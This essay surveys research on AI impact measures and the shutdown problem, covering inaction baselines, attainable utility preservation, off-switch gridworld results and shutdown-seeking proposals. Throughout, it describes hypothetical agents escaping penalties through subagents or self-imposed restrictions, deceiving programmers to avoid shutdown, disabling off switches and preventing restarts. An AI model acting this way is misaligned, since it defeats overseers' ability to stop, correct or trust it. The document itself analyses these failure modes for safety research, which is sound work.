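For an agent that is still working, the start of the task is probably the best of these dates, provided that its reward protects the result. An early date is less risky for an investigator, because she can measure everything back to January, including the moved stock, without anyone having to return the stock.

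## What happens when the comparison is renewed at every step?

All five dates in the warehouse example are fixed. A designer can instead move the date forward at each step, so that it always falls just before the agent's latest action. This gives the stepwise inaction baseline, s_t^(t − 1), in which each new comparison starts from the state the world has reached.

Researchers adopted this baseline to prevent offsetting. If an agent took a vase off a belt a minute ago, the vase is intact in both worlds, so the agent can't lower its penalty by putting it back. The null action also incurs no penalty at any step, because it makes the two worlds identical.

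The stepwise baseline is also easier to predict. For an agent that has run for a year, it requires predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing for one step, rather than what would have happened if it had done nothing all year, as the initial inaction baseline does. Vika adds that a program can compute the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, without knowing how many steps have passed since the agent started.

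### Measuring what the agent could still do

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, combines this baseline with a deviation measure called attainable utility. The full method is attainable utility preservation. Besides the agent's task, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. The agent is never asked to pursue them, and they serve only to measure what it could do. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for the null action, the penalty is

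Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward for an action becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅). Dividing by Scale keeps the result from depending on the units in which the designer happened to write the auxiliary goals.

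Turner uses other goals because designers often get the task reward wrong and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected goal will be, but spilled paint or a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve. An agent that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

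Suppose an agent is crossing a room and can wait, step around a vase or knock it over. Three auxiliary goals reward the agent for an intact vase, for standing at the window and for standing at the door. Let λ be 1.

| Auxiliary goal | Value if it waits | Value if it steps round | Value if it knocks the vase over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| At the window | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| At the door | 4 | 5 | 5 |
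| Total change | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Penalty after dividing by 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Suppose knocking the vase over earns a task reward of 1 because it is quicker, and stepping round it earns 0.8. After the penalties are subtracted, the agent is left with 0.4 for knocking it over and 0.7 for stepping round it, so it steps round.

Now suppose the task reward was so large that the agent knocked the vase over anyway. On the next step, the values after waiting are 0, 7 and 5, and waiting again carries no penalty. The vase is broken in both worlds. If the agent has glue and could raise the first value from 0 to 9 by mending the vase, the penalty for mending would be 9/12, or 0.75, which is more than the penalty for breaking it.

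This makes the stepwise inaction baseline the low-impact counterpart of the stopping standard. Under both, doing nothing from now on is always good enough, and repairing earlier damage counts as new influence, just as cancelling the daily payment does after the order to stop. But the stopping standard ignores everything before the order, including the original damage, whereas the stepwise penalty counts that damage once, when the agent acts.

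The penalty covers only changes in what the agent itself could achieve. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner gives the example of a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, which would never be penalized because it makes no such change. His main aim was to keep capable agents from acquiring power. He thinks a penalty that also distinguished between running over cats and running over pigeons would need some information about what people value.

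### Turner's comparison of baselines

Turner tested the choice of baseline on four small grids. In one, a careless agent pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out. In another, a person paces across the agent's path. The other two resemble Krakovna and colleagues' vase and sushi tests, but with a pallet on its way to a person instead of the sushi.

An agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, it lost 2 points on a score it could not observe. For each of 30 auxiliary goals, the program gave every state of the grid a random value between 0 and 1. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their grid. One learned by trial and error and used only the one-step formula above.

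| Agent | Crate | Person | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting state baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Interferes |
| Initial inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise, counting only losses | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise, learning by trial and error | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

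The starting state baseline again led to interference and the initial inaction baseline to offsetting. Only the stepwise agents got through all four.

Turner found that five random goals were enough to get good results. This was surprising because, if the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, a designer might have to generate an enormous number before one resembled the right goal.

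He also found a natural upper limit for λ. In the grids where reaching a goal square ended the episode, ending it reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the whole of Scale and the agent's reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. A designer can therefore start at 1 and lower λ until the agent does something useful. On these grids, lowering λ didn't lead straight to dangerous behaviour, as Armstrong and Levinstein had feared it might.

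Much of this success comes from the baseline. Turner expects that relative reachability would also pass if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. But attainable utility preservation needs far less computation because it doesn't have to compare every pair of states, and Turner later used it in the larger levels of SafeLife without losing performance on the task. The more recent *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes an extension of attainable utility preservation in its agent's objective. Turner's experiments did not involve agents built on language models, for which even choosing the auxiliary goals and estimating their values would be hard.

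### Charging for what comes later

The simplest version of the stepwise baseline misses most delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is in the air one step later. By the time it reaches the pavement, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage. The baseline would also miss the delayed effects of Yudkowsky's car painter. On the day it releases its nanomachines, very little has changed, and afterwards they multiply in both the actual world and the baseline.

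The usual remedy is to compare inaction rollouts instead of single states. The agent predicts what will happen if it drops the vase and then does nothing, and what will happen if it does nothing at all. The vase ends up broken in the first prediction and intact in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage at the moment it lets go.

But this creates a new problem, which Vika illustrates with a car. An agent gets a reward for driving to the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving at a constant speed even if the agent takes the null action. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the inaction rollout predicts that the car will run the light and hit the pedestrian, and the agent is penalized for this in advance, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome,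 so driving on adds no further penalty.

For example, suppose arriving earns a reward of 10, hitting the pedestrian counts as a deviation of 8, and nothing else affects the score. If the agent accelerates and drives on, it gets the reward minus a penalty of 8, for a total of 2. If it accelerates, brakes at the light and sets off again when the road is clear, it gets a second penalty of 8, because braking changes the outcome by as much as accelerating did. Its total is then −6, so it scores higher by running the pedestrian over. If the penalty counted only losses, braking would add no penalty, but the agent would also have no reason to brake, and a small bonus for arriving early would be enough to make it drive on.

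Under the initial inaction baseline, the car in the comparison world never left home, and the pedestrian is alive. The agent ends up with 10 if it brakes and 2 if it drives on, so it brakes.

Armstrong commented that the example shows the need for some understanding of what matters, since killing a pedestrian is bad but startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Vika replied that the deviation measure should weigh the two. She objects to the stepwise baseline because it gives the agent no reason to undo either effect.

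The notation from earlier shows why one can't simply patch this. Let f be the quantity that the deviation measure tracks, such as the value of one auxiliary goal, and suppose the inaction rollouts run until time t with the same chance events. The charge for the action at step k is then

|f(s_t^(k+1)) − f(s_t^(k))|

Without the absolute value signs, the penalties for all the agent's actions up to T would add up to f(s_t^(T)) − f(s_t^(0)), because every term in between cancels. This sum is the comparison with the initial inaction baseline. In the car example, braking at the light would add −8 and cancel the penalty of 8 for accelerating. But putting the rescued vase back on the belt would also cancel the penalty for rescuing it. The absolute value signs remove both incentives. Vika describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting.

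Renewing the comparison at every step also penalizes steady control. Each turn of the wheel on a winding road is penalized as a separate deviation, because inaction would have led to a crash. Krakovna calls this a general fault of inaction rollouts that needs fixing. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a simpler, "dumber" policy and using it in place of inaction at every step. The comparison world would then contain a mediocre driver instead of an absent one, but the comparison would still not measure damage that either driver had already done.

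### Handing the work to another machine

If the null action is always free, an agent might try to arrange things so that it never needs to take any other. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, works out how. A robot stands on a grid beside the parts of a second robot. It gets its reward when either robot first steps on a blue button. For the penalty there is a single auxiliary goal, which pays out when either robot first steps on a red button, and sooner is better. The penalty therefore measures changes in how quickly the first robot could get the red button pressed. Without rollouts, it can escape the penalty as follows:

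1. It assembles the second robot but leaves off the legs. The quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, so the auxiliary value doesn't change and there is no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the first robot would like done.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the second robot on. Because of the two idle turns, the second robot can neither help nor hinder a walk to the red button, so there is still no penalty.
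4. From then on, the first robot takes only null actions. The actual world and the baseline could differ only through its latest action, and that was the null action, so the penalty is zero at every step.

After two turns the second robot can do anything. The last step doesn't depend on red buttons or on attainable utility. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, explains that it works for every deviation measure, including a comparison of billions of facts about the world. An investigator who applied the same test to a halted system would also find no influence, however active its subagents were.

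Krakovna replied in the comments that nobody should use this baseline without inaction rollouts, since it then fails to penalize any delayed effect, with or without subagents. With rollouts, the first robot has to predict what will happen if it switches on the second and then does nothing. If the second robot would achieve any of the auxiliary goals in that time, the first is penalized for building it. Armstrong's example escapes the penalty only because the second robot never goes near the one thing the penalty measures. A designer could choose better goals, for example one that gives reward in every state except the state before the second robot was built. The designer would only have to recognise that starting state and wouldn't need to define a subagent, which Armstrong considers an unsolvable problem.

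The rollouts have to use inaction. *(In)action rollouts* points out that one could predict the future under any fixed policy instead, and Armstrong shows how a subagent could exploit this. The first robot programs the second, its subagent, to behave well as long as the first follows the rollout policy, and to do as it likes otherwise. Every rollout then predicts good behaviour. In reality the first robot stands still, which departs from the rollout policy, so the second robot is free at once. If the rollout policy is inaction, the trick fails, because the prediction matches what the first robot really does.

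Armstrong accepted that inaction rollouts penalize creating a subagent but doubted that the penalty would be large enough. Designers want the agent to do something, so they will set the penalty low enough to permit some useful actions. The agent then only needs a subagent whose penalty is smaller than the penalty for doing the job safely. The agent incurs that penalty only once, and a clever subagent could control its effects on the auxiliary goals much more finely than an ordinary action can.

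Krakovna agreed that building a subagent could lower an agent's total penalty, and the sum of penalties above shows how. An agent that drives along the winding road itself incurs a penalty for every turn of the wheel. If it builds a driver instead, it incurs one penalty for the difference between a world with that driver and a world without it, and the driver's turns add no further penalties. That single penalty may be small, because the net effect is only that the car reaches its destination. Building a subagent thus amounts to switching from the stepwise baseline to an initial inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does.

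This seems to me a partial success for the rollouts.

They penalize the agent for releasing something like the nanomachines, which the one-step comparison does not. But the penalty is only as accurate as the agent's forecast, and once it has been applied, the agent has no reason to recall the machines.

### Subagents under the initial inaction baseline

Under the initial inaction baseline, the first robot can't empty the comparison by standing still, because the comparison world was fixed before it built anything. Whether a subagent helps then depends on what the penalty counts. Armstrong's results are as follows:

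| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world | Subagent escapes | Subagent doesn't escape |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Subagent escapes | Subagent doesn't escape |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Subagent escapes | Subagent mostly escapes |

If the penalty counts facts about the world, it makes no difference which robot changed them. Penalties on the agent's abilities are more complicated.

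A penalty on gains penalizes the first robot for becoming more able to press the red button. The robot can reach the blue button by a short corridor that passes close to the red button, or by a longer route. Taking the short corridor would bring it within a step or two of the red button and incur the penalty. So it takes the longer route, or builds a second robot and sends that down the short corridor. If it builds the second robot, the first stays where it started, and its own ability to press the red button hasn't changed.

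To avoid the penalty, the first robot must give up control of the second. If it could shout "go south" and the second would obey, it could have the red button pressed within a turn, and the penalty would apply. The second robot must also stay off the red button, because otherwise the first could get it pressed by waiting. So the second robot may acquire the power to do what the penalty measures, as long as it doesn't use that power. This is a serious loss for a method meant to keep agents from acquiring power.

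To include the second robot's abilities in the penalty, a designer would first have to define what counts as a robot with abilities. Armstrong imagines the first robot setting a boulder rolling towards the blue button instead. It would make no sense to measure how quickly the boulder could reach the red button, because it can't change course. But a robot with fixed programming can't change course either, and it is hard to say why its programming should count differently from the boulder's momentum.

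A penalty on losses works better. Suppose there is only one set of legs. If the first robot gives them away, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for losing that ability. It can avoid the penalty only by building a second robot that obeys it, so that it can still get the button pressed.

Attainable utility preservation normally penalizes both gains and losses in ability, so a subagent would have to obey its maker just enough to prevent a loss without producing a gain. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could manage this. He compares it to a man who has to keep constant the amount of cash he could get. The man can spend what is in his wallet, provided he keeps a bank card. In the extreme case, the subagent locks its maker in a box and promises to obey its orders, but the maker never gives any. The maker's measured abilities are much as before, while the subagent is free to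 gather power.

These examples use a grid and one auxiliary goal, and Armstrong concedes that a large set of goals would impose many more constraints. But he argues that he found these loopholes himself, and that a more intelligent agent with more available actions could probably satisfy more constraints than he could.

### Restricting one's own options

An agent can exploit the same weakness without building anything. The penalty depends on what the agent could do, so the agent may be able to lower it by making some actions impossible for itself.

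Suppose a robot starts seven squares from a red button. It gets a reward of 3 for reaching a blue button, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the red button. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, so an auxiliary reward n steps away is worth 0.8^n. Moving from n steps away to m steps away incurs a penalty of |0.8^n − 0.8^m|.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
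|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route: 8 steps, passing 3 squares from the red button | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Long route: 46 steps, going as far as 30 squares from it | Almost 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block all moves south for 40 turns, then take the short route | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The red button lies south of the short route. On that route, the robot is penalized as it approaches the button and again as it moves away. If it first blocks its own moves south, it is penalized once for losing quick access to the button. Walking past the button then adds no further penalty, because the robot can't turn towards it until the block ends. This is the only plan that scores better than staying put.

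The robot gives up the option of going south, which it would not have used anyway, only because that option affects the penalty. This makes it time-inconsistent, meaning that it would pay to restrict its future self's choices. Someone who controlled the lock could charge it for doing so. The effect depends on the numbers, however. If each step of delay multiplied rewards by 0.99 instead of 0.8, blocking would leave the robot worse off than walking past.

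Armstrong at first attributed the problem to the stepwise baseline, which changes the robot's standard of comparison at every step, but later traced it to the optimisation inside the penalty. Q_i is what the agent would achieve if it did its best for goal i, so it depends on the actions available to the agent. The starting state baseline and the initial inaction baseline have the same problem when they use this measure. If the penalty depended only on the previous and present states, and not on what the agent could do next, it would be an ordinary reward, and the agent would gain nothing by restricting its own future actions.

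This diagnosis depends on how the robot is described. One can describe a robot that has jammed its own steering as having fewer actions, or as having the same actions in a world where the steering is jammed. Under the second description, the penalty is an ordinary reward and the robot counts as time-consistent, even though it would still jam the steering.

A penalty on facts about the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent could do. With the initial inaction baseline, it also prevents subagents from escaping. But then the designer again has to choose the facts and their weights, which Turner's random goals had made unnecessary, and the agent again has a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

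## How does each standard affect an agent's incentives around its own shutdown?

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve, and few events change that more than a shutdown. A designer who adds this penalty to stop the agent from breaking vases therefore also affects how it treats its off switch. The three standards can have a similar effect if an agent pursues one of them as a goal. The simplest case is an agent whose goal is to shut down.

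### Switching off and doing nothing else

An agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest expected score. Arbital describes a shutdown utility function as one that makes an intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else. To exclude objects like rocks, which also do nothing, the definition only covers agents that would make paperclips if they had a paperclip goal instead. The agent must also shut down harmlessly even when every other outcome is just as easy to reach. For example, it should just cut the power even if it could destroy its data centre as easily.

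If every outcome had the same score, the agent would have no incentive either to act or to stop. Its behaviour would then depend on details of its software that nobody chose for that purpose. According to Arbital, its internal systems would keep running and might do something coherent and harmful. For example, an agent in the middle of a construction job might carry on building.

A goal of staying off forever ranks the outcomes, but it can reward drastic action. Suppose an agent scores 1 if nobody ever restarts it and 0 otherwise. If it switches off quietly, it may have a 95% chance of staying off. If it first destroys the computers that could run it, the chance may rise to 99%, so it destroys them. Arbital describes an extreme case in which a subagent consumes all the matter in the universe.

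A commenter on the entry suggests requiring the agent only to make the chance of running a power-off routine greater than 99.999%, so that it gains nothing by pushing the chance any higher. The commenter adds that an AI might get around this limit by copying itself, since the original could run the routine while the copy carried on. The limit also gives the agent no reason to prefer gentle ways of reaching 99.999% to violent ones.

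### Getting the agent to accept the button

A shutdown goal has to take effect at the right moment. Soares and colleagues consider an agent whose shutdown goal applies if its programmers press a shutdown button and whose normal goal applies otherwise. The agent acts once, sees whether they press the button, and then acts again. Because it plans ahead, its first action depends on how much value it expects under each goal.

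Suppose the normal task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. At a cost of 1 to the task, the agent can deceive them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

| Payoff for shutting down | Leaves the programmers alone | Deceives them | Alarms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
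| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent deceives the programmers to keep running. If it is too high, the agent alarms them, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do deliberate harm to get them to press the shutdown button. When its normal goal and its shutdown goal are worth the same, the agent leaves the programmers alone.

However, the score an agent expects from its normal goal changes as it works. An agent that wins the lottery can achieve much more, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction, based on a technique of Armstrong's, that makes the agent expect the same score whether or not somebody presses the shutdown button, whatever it does first. The agent would then not sacrifice any of its normal goal just to change the chance of a press.

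The correction works badly for anything the agent leaves running. Suppose the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take an extra minute. The shutdown goal might give a score of −1,000 to machines that keep going, but the correction adds the lost 1,000 back, so the agent skips the extra minute of work.

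The same would apply if a designer wrote the dated inaction standard into the shutdown goal, though Soares and colleagues don't discuss this. The agent would start cleaning up as soon as somebody pressed the button. Until then, it would have no reason to make its work easy to undo, because the correction would offset any loss from the mess.

The agent may also press the button itself. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects a score of 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the task is worth 10. The correction makes the case where the button is pressed worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known method met all their conditions.

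This work may suggest more certainty than we have about how strongly agents would resist shutdown without such methods. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the assumptions behind the prediction of resistance need more defence. Knowing the source and extent of any resistance would help designers decide whether the benefits of the remedies outweigh their drawbacks.

### Agents that seek shutdown

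In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose deliberately making shutdown an AI's only final goal and putting obstacles in its way. The designers might keep the off button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open it in exchange for useful work. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill against people.

One proposed definition of shutdown is that the AI's use of computing power falls below a threshold. This makes the stopping standard the AI's goal, so an AI that had set up a daily payment as part of its work would achieve its goal even if the payments continued.

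Anyone who uses this definition also has to decide what counts as the AI. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI might consider itself identical to all its copies and similar versions, and try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were all off. An AI with a narrower view of itself could presumably leave the copies running.

They worry less about subagents. They argue that an AI that builds another AI faces the same risks as people do, so it has a reason to make its subagent safe and might well give it a shutdown goal too. But this argument is weak for anything the subagent does after its maker has shut down, because by then the maker has achieved the only thing it cared about.

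Goldstein and Robinson's case for the proposal rests partly on a difference between shutdown and other goals. An AI that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may go on making and counting them forever, which they call entrenchment. An AI whose goal is to shut down can't keep checking once it has succeeded, and while it is still thinking it can be sure that it hasn't. Any entrenchment would have to happen before shutdown. For example, an AI might disempower humanity before trying to shut down, so that people couldn't stop it from trying again if it failed. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be riskier for the AI than just trying to shut down, and that people who noticed could let it shut down.

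That reply works less well if the AI wants to stay off. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. They think an AI seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. But the problem of restarts returns if the shutdown has to be permanent. If an AI fears failing to shut down, people can shut it down on the spot, but they can't prove to it that nobody will ever turn it back on.

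A shutdown-seeking AI might also misbehave so that people switch it off. If they ask it for cute pictures of animals, for example, it might produce disturbing ones. People could respond with a slow shutdown, reducing its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone. Doing the work properly would then be a better way for the AI to get shut down.

### Quick and graceful

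In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops a similar idea as a failsafe. The AI's first goal is to shut down, and its second, if it can't, is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments), with the off switch between them. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is enough to reach the switch. For instance, if they are worried about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public web page and have the AI shut down as soon as anyone visits it.

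Conitzer wants the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly, without influencing the world much". Blowing up the world would switch the AI off, but it wouldn't be graceful, and neither would launching other AIs first to make sure the shutdown succeeded. Speed matters because an AI that could shut down but waits might use the time to make major changes to the world to ensure that its plan and backup plans couldn't fail.

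Other parts of an AI's training could cause a delay. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that has learned to complete every objective it receives. It might put off its first goal until it had achieved the second as well as possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another possible cause. An agent that gets some reward for steps towards shutdown may come to value the steps themselves and stay on to keep collecting the reward.

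Designers must also choose between two versions of the goal:

- If the AI aims to press the button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down. It could then go on to acquire resources to make sure the press had registered, or press the button over and over.
- If the AI aims to be off, it may find another way to get there, such as blowing up the world.

Conitzer suggests combining them, so that the AI's goal is to shut itself down by pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson also mention the first danger, and note that an AI trained to press a button may learn to care about the button and disconnect it.

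The demand for grace is about how the AI shuts down and doesn't require it to repair anything it did while pursuing its second goal. A quick shutdown would also leave little time for repairs. Conitzer does consider one effect that could outlast the AI. If people keep an AI completely sealed off and read its work only after shutting it down, the work might be designed to trick them into restarting the AI outside the sandbox. An AI might prepare such a trick if it thought people might already be looking.

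A sudden shutdown can itself do harm. If an AI spends years failing to reach the switch, people may come to depend on it heavily before it succeeds. Conitzer says they might be able to go back to an earlier version if the damage wasn't too immediate. He therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves.

He thinks research on low impact complements his proposal, because a good impact measure could help ensure that the AI presses the button and does nothing else. But he doesn't specify a baseline, and the choice of baseline made a large difference in experiments with off switches.

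### Experiments with an off switch

Turner built a fifth grid for this purpose. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends unless it disables an off switch within the first two steps. It can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail its task. Krakovna and colleagues tried their own penalties in the same kind of environment. (The caption of their results table calls it the vase environment by mistake.)

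The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility:

| Baseline | What the penalty counts | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Losses only | Leaves the switch alone | Not tested |
| Starting state | Losses and gains | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
| Initial inaction | Losses only | Disables it | Disables it |
| Initial inaction | Losses and gains | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
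| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Losses only | Not tested | Disables it |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Losses and gains | Not tested | Leaves the switch alone |
| Stepwise inaction, one step only | Losses and gains | Not tested | Disables it |

An agent that does nothing in this grid soon gets shut down, so the comparison world under both inaction baselines is one where the agent is shut down. If the agent disables the switch, it has more options than it has in that world. A penalty on losses alone doesn't count these extra options, so the agent receives no penalty for disabling the switch. If gains are penalized as well, the agent receives a large penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hold the agent back from making desirable changes.

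The stepwise agent without rollouts failed for a different reason. Its penalty for disabling the switch was small because, if it waited a step, it could still disable the switch on the next. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.996, the value Turner used. Staying on indefinitely is then worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1. With a rollout, the penalty is 250 because it compares disabling the switch and then doing nothing with doing nothing from the start.

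The two groups disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Turner's agent left it alone only when the penalty strength λ was above 1, and his standard setting was 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues kept the best of eight penalty strengths, some of them very high, which may explain why they recorded a success.

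A commenter on Vika's post proposed comparing the results of each action with the current state. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. In the current state the agent is on and able to stay on, so letting people switch it off would count as a huge loss of ability. The same objection applies to the starting state baseline, since the agent is on when it starts.

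These results also depend on how the test environment models shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues say that their finding about gains and losses doesn't hold in another test environment, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

### The three standards as goals

The agents in these experiments had some other task, and the penalty only restrained them. An agent might instead have one of the standards as its goal after receiving an order to stop. Its likely incentives, which are inferences from the definitions and not experimental results, would be:

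| Goal after the order to stop | Reason to delay shutdown in order to clean up? | Reason to prevent a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Take no new action until somebody restarts you | No | No |
| Never act again | No | Yes |
| Match the world in which you did nothing from date k | Yes | No, and a restart may help |
| Match the world in which you never existed | Yes | Yes, by quiet means |

The first two goals are both versions of the stopping standard. Under the first, a restart doesn't count against the agent, so it has nothing to gain by preventing one. If the designer writes "never act again" instead, a restart does count against the agent, which gives it a reason to prevent one. Neither version affects what the agent does before the shutdown order, so it could still build a subagent or stop people from giving the order.

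The dated inaction standard rewards delaying shutdown. The agent that set up the daily payment gets closer to its comparison world if it stays on long enough to cancel the payment, and closer still if it recovers the money already paid. The standard also creates a danger of entrenchment, because the agent can never be certain that its clean-up is complete and so has a reason to stay on and keep checking. Soares and colleagues have a similar worry about telling an agent to keep its subagents obedient no matter what, since it might use up valuable resources checking them repeatedly. If somebody switches the agent off halfway through the repairs, a restart would let it finish them.

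This standard may even give the agent a reason to resist the order. In the off-switch grid, the shutdown comes whatever the agent has done, so it also happens in the comparison world. But people often order a shutdown because of something the agent did. Suppose the warehouse manager stops the agent because it cancelled the company's insurance. In the world where the agent did nothing, the manager may have had no reason to give the order. If so, the agent is still on in that world, and a measure based on its abilities would penalize it for obeying, just as a comparison with the current state would. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this problem because, by the time the agent responds, the manager has given the order in both worlds.

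Under the never-existed standard, the comparison world contains no AI, so the agent has a reason to be off and to stay off. But it also has more to undo than under any other standard, including the licence fee and everything people did because the AI was there, so it has a reason to stay on for now. Seizing resources to prevent a restart would be a huge deviation under any broad measure, so the agent would do better to prevent one by deleting its own files or persuading its owner that the software had never worked.

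Conitzer's demand for speed can therefore conflict with an impact measure that uses the initial inaction baseline, which can reward an AI for staying on to make repairs. The stepwise baseline with rollouts would penalize new damage without rewarding repairs. But attainable utility preservation, which Conitzer cites as one of the complementary methods, heavily penalizes an AI for switching itself off, because it would lose all the abilities it keeps by doing nothing. Turner intended this, because he wants agents to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut themselves down. Conitzer's AI has to shut itself down, so its designers would need to make the reward for shutdown larger than the penalty, or else measure facts about the outside world, which should hardly change when a program in a sandbox stops running.

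## Can plans be made so that they can be stopped at any moment with little left behind?

A designer can apply a standard before an agent acts as well as afterwards, by allowing only plans that would leave little to erase no matter when someone stopped them.

In the abortable version of Yudkowsky's car-painting plan, the AI builds the nanomachines so that a single abort instruction makes them all destroy themselves, including any copies. The AI should need to do very little to carry out the instruction. The unfinished plan and the abort routine together must have minimal impact, which rules out removing the machines by burning down the street.

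The AI also needs a reason to use the routine. Arbital's abort utility function would provide one by giving the AI the goal of safely ending all earlier plans before shutting down. With this goal, the AI would also keep its log files when it suspends itself to disk.

Turner once proposed a similar requirement, which he called shutdown-safe. An impact measure should penalize any plan that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent midway. A skilled juggler of bombs does no damage as long as he keeps catching them, but few people would call his plan low-impact. Turner added that plans that are safe only when complete are also more likely to go wrong if a single step fails. He no longer endorses grading measures against the list of criteria that included this one, but the requirement makes sense on its own.

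### A limit for every halting time

The requirement can be written as a constraint. As before, s_t^(T) is the world at time t if the agent halts at T, and s_t^(0) is the initial inaction baseline. A plan is acceptable if

d(s_t^(T), s_t^(0)) ≤ B, for every halting time T and every later time t

where B is a bound that the designer chooses. Because the condition covers every later t, it includes delayed effects such as a vase that breaks after the agent has halted.

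This version assumes that the agent stops immediately. To allow for an abort routine, the designer replaces s_t^(T) with the world in which the order to stop comes at T, the agent runs the routine, and then goes idle. The comparison starts when the routine ends. The designer should also limit how long the routine can take, or the agent could spend years on it.

Vika's car example shows how the constraint differs from an impact penalty. Hitting the pedestrian counted as a deviation of 8. If B is 5, the agent may not accelerate, even if it plans to brake at the light, because someone might disable it before it gets there. The agent could comply by first fitting an emergency brake that works without the agent. A penalty based only on the finished journey would not reflect the danger, since the pedestrian is alive at the end. A penalty that uses the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts would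 reflect it, but would also penalize the agent for braking, which the constraint does not.

Limiting the total of those stepwise charges to B would also satisfy the constraint, at least for a measure that tracks a single quantity, because a deviation can't exceed the sum of the changes that produced it. But this limit is stricter than necessary. If B were 10, the constraint would let the agent accelerate and then brake, but the limit on total charges would not, because the two actions are charged 8 each, or 16 in total.

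The constraint also gives the agent less reason to offset its own work. An agent that has rescued a vase gets no reward for being further below the bound, so it has a reason to put the vase back on the belt only if it needs room under the bound for something else.

Before each irreversible step, the agent has to predict whether the result would be acceptable if that step were its last. If the result would be unacceptable, the agent must skip the step, reduce its effect, or first arrange for something else to limit the consequences.

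### A payment that lapses and a message that doesn't

The agent in the £10 example set up a daily payment with no end date, so by day 20 the owner had lost £180, even though the agent halted on day 8. Suppose instead that each authorisation lasts a week and the agent has to renew it. The first covers days 3 to 9. If the agent halts at the end of day 8, one more payment goes out and the owner's loss stops at £70. With daily renewal, it stops at £60.

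Expiry limits what happens after the halt but not what the agent spends while it runs. With daily renewal and a bound of £100, the agent would still have to stop after the tenth payment.

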